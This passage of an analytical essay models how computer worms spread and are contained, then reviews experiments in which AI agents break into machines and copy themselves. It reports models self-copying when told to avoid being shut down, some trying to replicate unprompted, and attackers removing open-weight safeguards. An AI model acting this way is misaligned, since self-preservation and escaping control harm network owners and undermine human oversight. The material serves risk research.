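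The objection therefore still holds in a narrower form. The worms that spread across the internet were written to do so, and none of the accidents described here spread that way. Computer worms differ in this respect from influenza, which nobody has to create, but not from nuclear weapons, which someone has to build.

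## What stops worm outbreaks and how much harm they have done

The containment reading of Casado's claim is that programs can multiply exponentially, but the growth always stops before it does catastrophic harm. How reassuring this is depends on what stopped earlier outbreaks.

### Every exponential ends

Casado told Sriram Krishnan that computing trends level off "100% of the time". Worm outbreaks do level off, since no worm can infect more machines than exist, but so do bacterial growth and bomb explosions. The important questions are how high the limit is and whether people can respond before the growth reaches it.

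A worm can infect a very large number of computers before it runs out of targets. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours. Halstead and Righetti put its doubling time at 1.2 hours and say that about 400 million computers ran versions of Windows that it could attack if their owners hadn't patched the flaw. Infecting all of them would have taken almost eleven more doublings, or another 13 hours at that rate. Growth would then have flattened into the S-shaped curve that Casado expects, with hundreds of millions of computers infected.

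Casado also said that computing technologies tend to level off and then rise again after "new fixes". Worms have a similar history. One worm runs out of hosts, then somebody finds a flaw in different software, and the next worm has a new set of hosts to infect.

### What slows an outbreak

The logistic equation contains only one brake, the shrinking supply of uninfected hosts. The Kermack-McKendrick model, which epidemiologists use, adds a second by allowing for victims who recover or die. For a worm, the number of active infections changes like this:

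dI/dt = β × S × I − γ × I

Here I is the number of hosts spreading the worm and S is the number still vulnerable. The infection rate, β, is the rate at which one infected host infects any particular vulnerable one, and γ is the rate at which infected hosts stop spreading the worm. The outbreak grows only while β × S is greater than γ, or equivalently, while R is above 1. Patching healthy machines lowers S, cleaning or disconnecting infected ones raises γ, and filtering the worm's traffic lowers β.

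Zou and colleagues found that even this model did not fit Code Red. It removes only infected machines, although people also patch healthy ones during an outbreak. It also treats the infection rate, β, as constant, although Code Red slowed its own spread by clogging some routers. Their "two-factor" model includes both effects. It explains why the number of scans fell in the last hours before the worm was due to stop at midnight, which the logistic curve cannot do because it only rises.

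The two-factor model also implies that Code Red had infected only about 60 per cent of the vulnerable computers online by 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues believed it had infected nearly all of them by then. If the model is right, patching, filtering and congestion kept many computers from being infected. But the worm had already doubled about 18 times, and less than one more doubling would have taken it from 60 per cent to all of them.

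Patching does more good before an outbreak. The share of vulnerable machines that must be patched to stop a worm is 1 − 1/R, the same rule that applies to epidemics. That share was 94 per cent for Code Red, if its R was about 16, and 99.7 per cent for Slammer, with an R of nearly 300. Patching fewer machines can still help a great deal. With 90 per cent patched, Code Red would have had an R of 1.6, and infections would have doubled about twice a day instead of twice an hour, giving administrators time to act.

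Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly in response to worms. The following year it changed the default settings of Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 per cent, according to Halstead and Righetti. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users still took around 100 days to install patches. Halstead and Righetti think that a patch for widely used software now takes between two weeks and three months to reach 90 per cent of users, though they found little recent data. A software maker can't issue a patch for a flaw it doesn't know about.

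Differences between computers also limit a worm, because an attack that works on one system often fails on another. Code Red's attack used a memory address that was correct for Windows 2000 but wrong for Windows NT, so it could not infect NT machines running the same web server. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users whose computers WannaCry had infected. This protection is only partial, because hundreds of millions of computers run the same few operating systems.

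Filters ended most email worms, which were the most common kind in the early 2000s. By 2004, Microsoft's filter caught more than 90 per cent of unwanted mail. If a filter stops nine in ten of a worm's messages, it cuts R to a tenth of what it was. Filters that people install during an outbreak can come far too late, as happened with Slammer. Newer security software monitors for suspicious behaviour, such as one machine scanning a whole network, and can react without waiting for a person. It might even catch a worm that uses an unknown flaw.

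An automatic response can also stop a worm regardless of its speed. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, treat a worm as a branching process, in which each copy makes a random number of others, and use this to design a strategy that stops it early. Such a strategy could, for example, cut off any machine that tries more than a set number of new addresses. Code Red had about 360,000 possible victims among 4.3 billion addresses, so a copy needed about 12,000 random scans to find one. A limit of 10,000 would have kept R below 1, however fast the copies scanned. For Slammer, which had fewer possible victims, a limit of 50,000 would have been enough. But the limit would have to cover nearly all the vulnerable machines, and it wouldn't stop a worm that found its targets in an address book.

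Defenders can protect everyone at once by acting at a central point of control, such as the npm registry or Mirai's server. Immunising the best-connected machines can also protect the rest of a network. A survey of network research, *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), describes a model of a growing network in which protecting 20 per cent of the hubs prevents infection.

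### Why some infections persist

Many computer viruses have lasted far longer than one might expect, given that an infection should disappear if R falls below 1. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, analysed records of 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000. A large share vanished within two months. The rest died out slowly, with characteristic lifetimes of six to fourteen months depending on the type, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks.

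They explained this by the shape of the network. In a scale-free network, most computers have few links, but a few hubs have very many. A hub is easy to infect and can infect many others, so a virus can persist where it would die out in a more evenly connected network. In the idealized case of an infinitely large network, the threshold disappears and any virus can persist, however slowly it spreads.

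That sounds alarming, but the same calculation shows that a slow virus infects hardly anybody. In their model, the share of infected computers settles at approximately:

ρ = 2 × e^(−1/(mλ))

In this model, λ is the rate of infection along each link divided by the rate at which owners clean their machines, and m is the number of links each new computer makes when it joins. If m is 3 and λ is 0.065, about 1.2 per cent of computers have the virus at any time. Halving λ reduces this to about 0.007 per cent.

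This kind of persistence fits the containment reading, because the virus never takes over. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wrote that real data had never shown an exponential increase of a virus in the wild, which is almost exactly Casado's claim. Their data ended sixteen months before Code Red. The viruses they studied mostly travelled in files that people exchanged, so each one could spread only after somebody opened a file or started a computer from an infected disk.

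Later work weakened the result for real networks. *The Spread of Viruses and Bugs in Self Organizing Networks* (2011) points out that the threshold is not zero in a network of finite size. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found that clustering, the tendency of a computer's neighbours to be linked to each other, also gives some protection. The shape of the network has little effect on the spread of a worm like Code Red, which picks addresses at random instead of following links.

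Conficker, a worm that criminals released in 2008, is a more troubling example of persistence. It infected about ten million computers, and people were still finding it on neglected machines more than ten years later. Its operators could send it new instructions but never used it for a major attack, apparently because they feared prosecution. Defenders' efforts to contain it are not very reassuring, since most of the harm it could have done depended on what its operators decided.

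### Fewer major worms since 2005

The best evidence for containment is that major worms have become rare. Halstead and Righetti use Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of large cyberattacks from 1998 to 2023, which includes 17 worms. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, one in 2007, and Conficker in 2008. The only two after 2009 were WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017.

The list includes only worms that affected a "significant" number of companies and, according to at least one public source, caused more than $800 million of damage. Johansmeyer doesn't define "significant" exactly, but more than 25 companies would certainly count.

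The second condition is a problem because many of those claims are very unreliable. The dataset lists $65 billion of damage for the SoBig worm, but at a single congressional hearing in 2003 different sources gave figures from $500 million to $30 billion. Figures for Melissa range from more than $80 million in its author's plea agreement to more than $1 billion in another source. Some of the early figures came from consultancies that didn't explain their methods and may have gained from frightening people. Johansmeyer shares these doubts, but he uses the highest available figure because he wants to show that cyber risk is lower than many people think, even on high estimates.

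If consultancies exaggerated more in the early 2000s than later, some early worms are on the list only for that reason, and part of the decline isn't real. Halstead and Righetti found no sign that the bias had changed over time, but they call the dataset weak evidence for the trend. The infection counts are somewhat better evidence. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers in 2000, and at least four other early worms passed a million.

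The list leaves out the Morris worm, which came too early, and Shai-Hulud, which came too late. It also omits Mirai. Johansmeyer had included Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel used to damage Iranian centrifuges, at $2.9 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti left it out because they don't think it did more than $800 million of damage. Since the list contains only worms that did a lot of damage, it can't show how many others defenders stopped early.

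Even so, the decline is probably real, because writing a successful worm has become much harder. One estimate is that ILOVEYOU took two weeks of one person's work. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a year of work by the kind of experts states can hire. The hardest part is developing what they call an "elite exploit". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. An elite one gives the attacker extensive control of a machine over a network without any action by the user, and works on more than ten million systems. They estimate that one costs between $100,000 and $10 million to develop.

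WannaCry and NotPetya used exploits that their creators didn't have to buy. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed a set of such exploits, including one called EternalBlue, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017. Both worms appeared within about two months. A single leak was enough to interrupt the long quiet period, which therefore seems to owe more to the difficulty of finding suitable flaws than to any fixed property of computers.

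### WannaCry

WannaCry used EternalBlue to enter Windows computers, encrypted the owners' files and demanded money to restore them. North Korea apparently released it to raise funds, but few victims paid, and the attackers could not match a payment to a particular computer.

Before encrypting anything, each copy of the WannaCry worm tried to contact a gibberish web address. If it got an answer, it did nothing further. Nobody owned the address until Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found it in the code and registered it about seven hours into the attack. This worked as a kill switch and prevented most further damage. Some infections continued, possibly in part because a few internet providers blocked the address without realising that reaching it stopped the worm.

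Hutchins has suggested that the worm escaped before its creators had finished it, which might explain the kill switch. Whatever the reason, they didn't have to include one. The security company Kryptos Logic said the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. The number of computers protected was lower, since some would have been infected repeatedly, but the company thought the worm could have infected tens of millions of machines without the switch.

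WannaCry's growth is less well documented than Code Red's. A doubling time of 1.2 hours gives fewer than six doublings in seven hours, but growing from one infected computer to 230,000 takes almost eighteen. The worm must therefore have started on several thousand machines at once or spread much faster at first. In one laboratory test it didn't grow exponentially, but the test network had only 50 hosts. Halstead and Righetti infer exponential growth mainly from how the worm spread and how far it got, which is reasonable but less direct than measuring the growth.

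The damage is also uncertain. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments, and some turned ambulances away. One study put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million, while the government estimated that the health service lost £92 million. Halstead and Righetti extrapolated the hospital study to the rest of the world and got about $1 billion, but they have little confidence in the assumptions. If each infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would have been about $4 billion, which they treat as an upper limit.

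### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared in June 2017 and looked like ransomware, but paying was useless because nobody could restore the files. Russia built it to damage Ukraine. It entered companies through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, then used EternalBlue and other methods to spread inside each company's network.

Inside those networks the worm did severe damage. It infected 90 per cent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70 per cent at the post office, where staff had tried to shut the machines down. A Ukrainian official said that it wiped a tenth of all the computers in the country and that half of those were beyond recovery. It got into the shipping company Maersk's worldwide network through one computer in the Ukrainian office that had M.E.Doc installed. Maersk nearly lost all its data, but one essential backup survived because a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline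 shortly before the attack. The worm also infected every Windows system in an American hospital network and harmed companies in Russia.

The usual estimate of about 670,000 infections comes largely from one anonymous expert in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study of the damage that explained its method. Its researchers added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They also compared those companies' customers with similar businesses that had no connection to the attack, and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total of $9.1 billion is about $12 billion in 2026 money. It may be too high, because rivals probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukrainian companies and all governments.

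A second method gives a much lower estimate of $2.6 billion. It starts with the Ukrainian finance minister's statement that the attack cost half a per cent of national income, then scales that up using the number of infections and the average income in other countries. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the academic study and estimate the damage at roughly $10 billion.

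### How much worse they could have been

Both worms did far less damage than they might have, partly for reasons unrelated to defence. WannaCry contained an off switch, and the attackers behind NotPetya aimed it at one country. Microsoft had also released a patch for the flaw months before each attack, so many computers were already safe. Nearly all potential victims would have been vulnerable to a worm that used an unknown flaw.

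Halstead and Righetti compare four estimates of what worst-case versions could have done in 2017. The last comes from the insurer Lloyd's.

| Assumption | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Assumes steady doubling and no response |
| NotPetya costs the whole world the same share of income as Ukraine | $408 billion | Relies on the finance minister's figure |
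| NotPetya destroys 5 per cent of the world's computers | $25 billion | Counts only the cost of new computers |
| A ransomware worm infects 250,000 to 613,000 companies | $85 billion to $193 billion | Some calculations are not public |

The third figure seems to be wrong. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, which at the assumed price of $500 each would cost $50 billion, not $25 billion.

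The highest figures are not believable. They come from assuming that a hundred times as many infections would do a hundred times as much damage, but a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest would do less additional harm. Defenders would also have had more time to disconnect machines as the growth slowed. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst case was around $100 billion. They think security has improved since then, and for a successful worm today they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion.

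Given that estimate, whether the containment reading is true depends heavily on what "catastrophic" means. SB 53, a later California law on AI safety, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm. By that standard NotPetya was a catastrophe, WannaCry probably was too, and the containment reading is already false. OpenAI tracks AI capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage, and no worm has caused close to that much.

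Worms have done very little harm compared with Casado's own examples. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people. The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT and killed roughly 100,000 people, and the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested released over 3,000 times as much energy. Money and deaths are hard to compare, but American regulators value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, NotPetya was about as bad as 1,000 deaths, and the worst case of $100 billion would be as bad as 10,000. Halstead and Righetti count only economic losses, so a worm that disabled many hospitals at once could do more harm than they estimate. Still, no known worm has killed nearly as many people as a nuclear bomb or a pandemic.

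### Fast spread and great harm are different things

The harm a worm causes depends on what it does to a computer and what people need that computer for, so exponential growth alone doesn't make a worm catastrophic. Conficker infected about fifteen times as many computers as NotPetya and did far less harm. Slammer was the fastest worm, but it carried no payload, and the damage came from the traffic it created. Destroying data is fairly easy once a worm is inside a computer, but physical destruction is much harder. A former head of the CIA reportedly put the total cost of the Stuxnet operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including the spies and the replica centrifuges for testing.

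A computer failure can also do great harm without growing exponentially. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. The fault did not spread from one machine to another, but it affected more than ten times as many machines as NotPetya infected.

Governments already restrict some dangerous things that don't multiply. An international treaty bans nerve agents as weapons, limits who may make them and requires inspections of chemical plants. So even if Casado were right that computers never show runaway growth, AI models might still need special rules. The history of worms doesn't show that they do, because worms existed long before large AI models. Someone who wants to restrict a model has to show that it adds to the danger.

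Casado asks about marginal risk, and Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate it for one case. They asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good track records to imagine that AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop elite exploits. In the default scenario, anybody could download the model, and it had no safeguards. The median expert gave a 41 per cent chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, about three and a half times the chance without the AI. The median forecaster's estimate tripled, to 15 per cent.

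These numbers are only modestly reliable. Eight experts and 13 forecasters took part in the first round, and only four experts in the second. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the report. Participants couldn't discuss their answers with each other. They estimated expected damage without better AI at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, about ten times what the record since 2009 suggests. Halstead and Righetti find those estimates implausible. Using their own model, they estimate that the first major worm would cause roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in extra damage a year.

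The imagined capability may be close. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but they answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that is much better at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti have not tested it in depth, but they think it is hard to rule out that a freely available model at that level, without safeguards, would meet their condition. AI can also help defenders find flaws and write patches. The danger is probably greatest in the weeks before owners install the patches, and Halstead and Righetti don't know whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the long run.

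Experts and forecasters also assessed two measures that apply to the model itself, the kind of rule Casado opposes. A company could keep the model on its own servers and train it to refuse dangerous requests, or give selected defenders four months with the model before releasing it to everyone. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought each measure would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but answers varied widely, and some participants expected very little effect.

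## AI agents that copy themselves

Past internet worms each relied on a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by repairing a few known flaws. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop to carry out multi-step tasks. Such an agent could work out a different way into each machine. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that copy themselves between computers in closed test networks. Their experiments give a first idea of how AI affects R, the generation time and the supply of hosts.

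### Copying onto an open machine

Slammer fit into a single packet, but an AI agent is far larger, mostly because of its model's parameters, or weights. The agent also needs software to run the model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and connects it to its tools. An agent can copy itself only if it can access the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT and Claude on servers they control.

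Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University, and his colleagues tested 32 models. Eleven copied themselves when given instructions such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a 70 per cent success rate in the group's tests, but that the agent already had access to the machine it copied itself to. WIRED reports that in Pan's more recent experiments, models also broke into remote systems and chose to copy themselves there to gain more resources.

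To copy itself, an agent has to get many steps right. If each of eight steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 43 per cent of the time. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests the steps separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. None of the seven leading models in the institute's trends report could do all of them. The models were good at obtaining computing power but had trouble installing copies on it and keeping their access.

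Some models try to copy themselves without being asked. Air and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who gave models access to a cluster of machines and found that more than half tried to copy themselves under pressure from their task. This matters a great deal to anyone worried about an AI acting against its owner's wishes, but much less to the growth of a worm, because a person can tell the agent to spread.

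### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, who work with the Berkeley AI safety group Palisade Research, tested agents on a web server that had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. In a single prompt, they told the agent to break in, find the login details and install a complete copy of a model and its harness. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The table shows results for the main models, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. The number after the hyphen in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. R is the success rate multiplied by the number of targets each copy tries, so the last column is one divided by the success rate.

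| Agent | What it installed | Successful runs | Targets per copy for R to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 of 25 | unknown |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | does not apply |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | does not apply |

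A copy of Qwen3.6-27B therefore has to try more than three such targets for R to exceed 1. This estimate is rough because 48 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 22 to 47 per cent, which puts the threshold between two and five targets.

Most machines on a real network would not have a flaw that the model could find. If one in twenty did, each copy would have to try more than 60 machines. Code Red had to try far more, about 12,000 addresses for every victim, but it tried several a second, whereas an agent may spend most of an hour on one machine.

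The 81 per cent success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is the figure most likely to be misread. Opus has no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B, and the next generation could attack only as well as Qwen does. If every agent gets four targets, Opus makes about 3.2 copies of Qwen and each of those makes fewer than 0.8 more, so R is below 1 and the outbreak ends after about 14 copies on average. If somebody kept Opus running and pointed it at new targets, the number of copies would grow only linearly, as it would if a technician were installing them, and Anthropic could close the account.

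Still, success rates have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent nine months later. GPT-5, however, failed in all 47 of its runs. A Qwen model went from 0 to 13 per cent between one version and the next, with no change in size. If an open-weight model matched Opus 4.6 at this task, two targets per copy would give an R of 1.6.

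AI companies have stopped treating self-replication as a reason to withhold a model. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed it from the list of capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards in the 2026 version of its safety policy. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects releases.

Success rates depend on how one counts refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so counting refusals as failures cuts its success rate from 19 to 7 per cent. An attacker could avoid these refusals. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that whoever controls the machine running an open-weight model can get around its safeguards.

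### Copies of copies

To be a replicator, a copy must make further copies as well as answer requests. Air and colleagues tested this by saving a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and having it attack a new server with a different flaw, then repeating the process with the copy it produced. The success rate fell from 19 per cent in the first step to 9 in the second and 6 in the third. At those rates, if each copy got only one try, a chain would complete all three steps about once in a thousand attempts.

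Copying a file of weights normally leaves them unchanged, so the fall doesn't mean that the copies were becoming less capable. In the second step, 94 per cent of runs gained full control of the server, more than in the first, but most of them failed later, while installing the next copy. When the researchers required each agent to start its successor by itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, each copy would need 16 targets to reach the threshold.

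They also ran one chain on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. It broke into the American machine, installed itself and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each.

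With a generation time of 54 minutes, the number of copies would double slightly faster than Code Red's did in August 2001 if every copy kept making more. But each copy in this test had only one target and then passed the job on, so the total rose by one at each step, and growth could only be linear even if every attempt succeeded.

### A week on a vulnerable network

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, let copies multiply for a week at a time on a network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones). Some were set up as servers or office computers and others as connected devices such as cameras. Each had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and every machine could reach every other.

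The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU). The researchers repeated the experiment 15 times, starting from one machine each time. On average, the agent took full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 of them. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations, and the average was about five.

Only 44 per cent of single attempts gained full control of the target. The others usually failed because the model chose a sensible attack but wrote faulty code for it. The worm spread as far as it did because other copies tried the same machine again, each in a slightly different way.

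The researchers also built tools to help the agents install themselves, because the model kept making errors at that step. With these tools, 88 per cent of the machines it controlled received a working copy. The experiment is therefore a fair test of what a model could do in a worm that somebody else had built, but not of whether it could invent one.

The number of copies grew from one to about 20 in seven days. That is 4.3 doublings, so the average doubling time was about 1.6 days. The Slammer worm's doubling time was 8.5 seconds, about 16,000 times shorter. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls each target requires.

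However, an average taken from the first and last counts does not show how the worm spread between them. If it had doubled every 1.6 days throughout, there would have been about nine copies after five days, but it had already reached half the network, or 16 to 17 machines. Guan and colleagues describe the growth as linear at first and slower later, when mostly difficult machines remained. The Toronto worm replicates, but its growth in these runs was not exponential, so Code Red remains much better evidence against Casado's claim.

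A network of 33 machines has room for only five doublings, so saturation could hide faster early growth. The fixed supply of computing power may matter more. The researchers had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so each run could process about ten requests to the model at a time, however many copies were making them. New copies added requests to the queue but no computing power. Slammer's growth also stopped being exponential when its copies had to share full network links.

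A released worm could try to get around this limit by capturing GPUs. Guan and colleagues tested that step separately on the five machines in their network that were meant to have GPUs, giving the agent administrator access at the start. The agent got the model running and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. If the worm in the main experiment had captured GPU machines as often as other machines, and had then launched copies on them at the rate seen in the separate test, it would have gained about two working GPUs in a week.

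The Toronto researchers did not measure the feedback loop that would make an AI worm most like a chain reaction, in which captured processors speed up the capture of more processors. They acknowledge that their worm may have spread faster than one that started with a single GPU and had to find the rest.

### More ways into each machine

AI most clearly increases the number of machines that can be infected. Suppose there are ten flaws, each present on 5 per cent of machines and distributed independently. A worm that can use only one of them can infect 5 per cent of machines, and repairing that flaw everywhere stops it. An agent that can use all ten can infect 40 per cent, and repairing one flaw everywhere reduces that only to 37 per cent. If each copy tries the same number of machines, R is also eight times as high for the agent as for the worm.

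Some weaknesses in the Toronto network were well-known software flaws, including the one that WannaCry and NotPetya used, and others were careless settings or default passwords. The agent exploited both types about equally often. A worm like this doesn't depend on a single sophisticated exploit, so the cost of developing such an exploit would deter attackers less.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The agent read public descriptions of these flaws during the run and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Outside the laboratory, attackers began using one of the flaws within ten hours of its publication. Patches reach most users far more slowly than that, so a worm that can look up newly published flaws has plenty of time to exploit them.

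Sceptics reply that the researchers made the tests too easy. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared test environments like Palisade's to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He has a point, since Guan and colleagues concede that their worm did not have to search for rare targets in a well-defended network or survive while defenders were looking for it.

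On the other hand, the researchers copied the planted flaws from lists of weaknesses that real attackers use, and they deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm. It left obvious traces that a real attacker would try to avoid, such as the same stolen password appearing on one machine after another. The success rates probably greatly overstate how well the worm would do at a well-run company, but they may not be far off for the neglected networks where old worms have survived for years.

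Dividing a network into sections would also help, since the Toronto worm could attack any machine from any other. Watching for the worm's traces would help too, because it took five days to reach half a network, which gives administrators far more time to respond than Slammer did. Guan and colleagues expect that time to shrink as models become faster and cheaper to run.

### Finding somewhere to run

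Experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* raised a more basic objection about the models' size. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One expert thought a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself because it needs so much computing power.

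The size of the weights makes copying them conspicuous but not especially slow. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.6-27B take up 54 gigabytes. A gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in about seven minutes, a small part of the 54 minutes that each step took in the chain across three continents. In some of Palisade's other runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of copying them from the machine it was on. That may look more like ordinary traffic, although a web server that suddenly downloads 54 gigabytes should still attract attention.

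To run on a new machine, the Toronto model needs a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which ordinary office computers do not have. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs have shipped in four years, and that most of them could hold the model. If only one in a thousand were open to attack, that would be at least 15,000 GPUs, enough for a single copy to double nearly 14 times.

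Scarcity therefore doesn't rule out a large outbreak, but it may make one easier to contain. Data-centre GPUs are expensive, and a relatively small number of companies run many of them. Those companies have good reason to notice unauthorised work on their chips.

The Toronto worm could also infect machines without a GPU, which sent their requests to a machine that had one. This gave the worm more places to attack from and hide in. But each of these copies adds requests to the GPU's queue, so a worm that infects a thousand cameras and one machine with a GPU can attack only about as fast as that GPU allows.

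### Cheap devices

Anthropic has investigated whether a self-copying AI model, or worm, could run without data-centre chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be months away from copying themselves across connected devices such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. They expect such a worm to be hard to shut down, but think it might spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

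The models that can currently do the copying don't fit on the devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device, so, as with Opus and Qwen, the model did not copy itself. None of the other open-weight models could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 controlling it.

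Getting in was also trivial, because each device had an open port that required no password. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. But some cheap television boxes do leave the factory with this port open, according to Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, and the Kimwolf botnet has infected more than two million devices, most of them television boxes.

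Small models can already do parts of the copying process. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with nine billion parameters could set up a running model on eight of nine types of hardware. Volný reports that its success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when each generation passed notes to the next. Such notes could supply the variation that exact copies lack, because an agent can pass on what it has learned without changing its weights.

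Speed is a much bigger problem. The researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, on 15 real television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, so each held a slice of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, a token being a word or part of one. If an attack took 300 calls to the model, each producing 500 tokens, the boxes would need more than four days to generate the tokens. Volný adds that setting up a copy took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours.

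A botnet as large as Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies, one for every 15 infected boxes, with the combined computing power of at most about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. One copy would need 17 doublings to reach that number, which would take about seven weeks if each doubling took three days. That leaves room for exponential growth, but it also gives defenders a long time to respond.

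When internet providers quarantined customers infected with the Mirai malware, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent among customers who received no notice, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. If infections disappear at a steady rate, the average one lasts 5.5 days with quarantine and about ten days without. AI agents removed at the same rate would each have to make more than one copy, on average, within that time to keep R above 1.

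A model spread over 15 machines stops working when any one of them is cleaned or unplugged, so without spares it would last only about nine hours on average with quarantine and 17 hours without. Setting up the next copy takes days, so at today's speeds a worm like this would die out even if it broke into every machine it tried, unless it kept plenty of spares ready. A model small enough to run on a single machine would not have this weakness, which is why the forecasts about small models matter.

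Zhou and Freeman think small models will match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have guessed the summer of 2027 (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*). Either date could be wrong, because both extend a trend in general ability to a task that small models have not yet completed. Anthropic stressed that it had not shown an AI system spreading by itself across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

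Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who helped write the main study of Mirai, doubts that the threat is so new. He told Engadget that the term "self-replicating" is somewhat of a misnomer, partly because Anthropic split the model between devices. That objection is weak, since 15 devices that run one model can count as one copy. He argues more persuasively that programmers already adapted Mirai to infect many kinds of device, and that AI would take over this work. He thinks this changes the economics of attack and defence without making anything new possible, but economics has had a large effect on how many worms there are.

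### Copying only the instructions

An AI agent can copy itself without copying its model. The Alignment Forum essay *personality self replicators* points out that OpenClaw and similar agents get their identity from text files that total about 50 kilobytes. A person or the agent itself could put those files on another machine and connect them to a model that a company runs online. The files are about a million times smaller than the weights of Qwen3.6-27B, and the machine that holds them needs no GPU, so the sceptics' objections about size and hardware don't apply.

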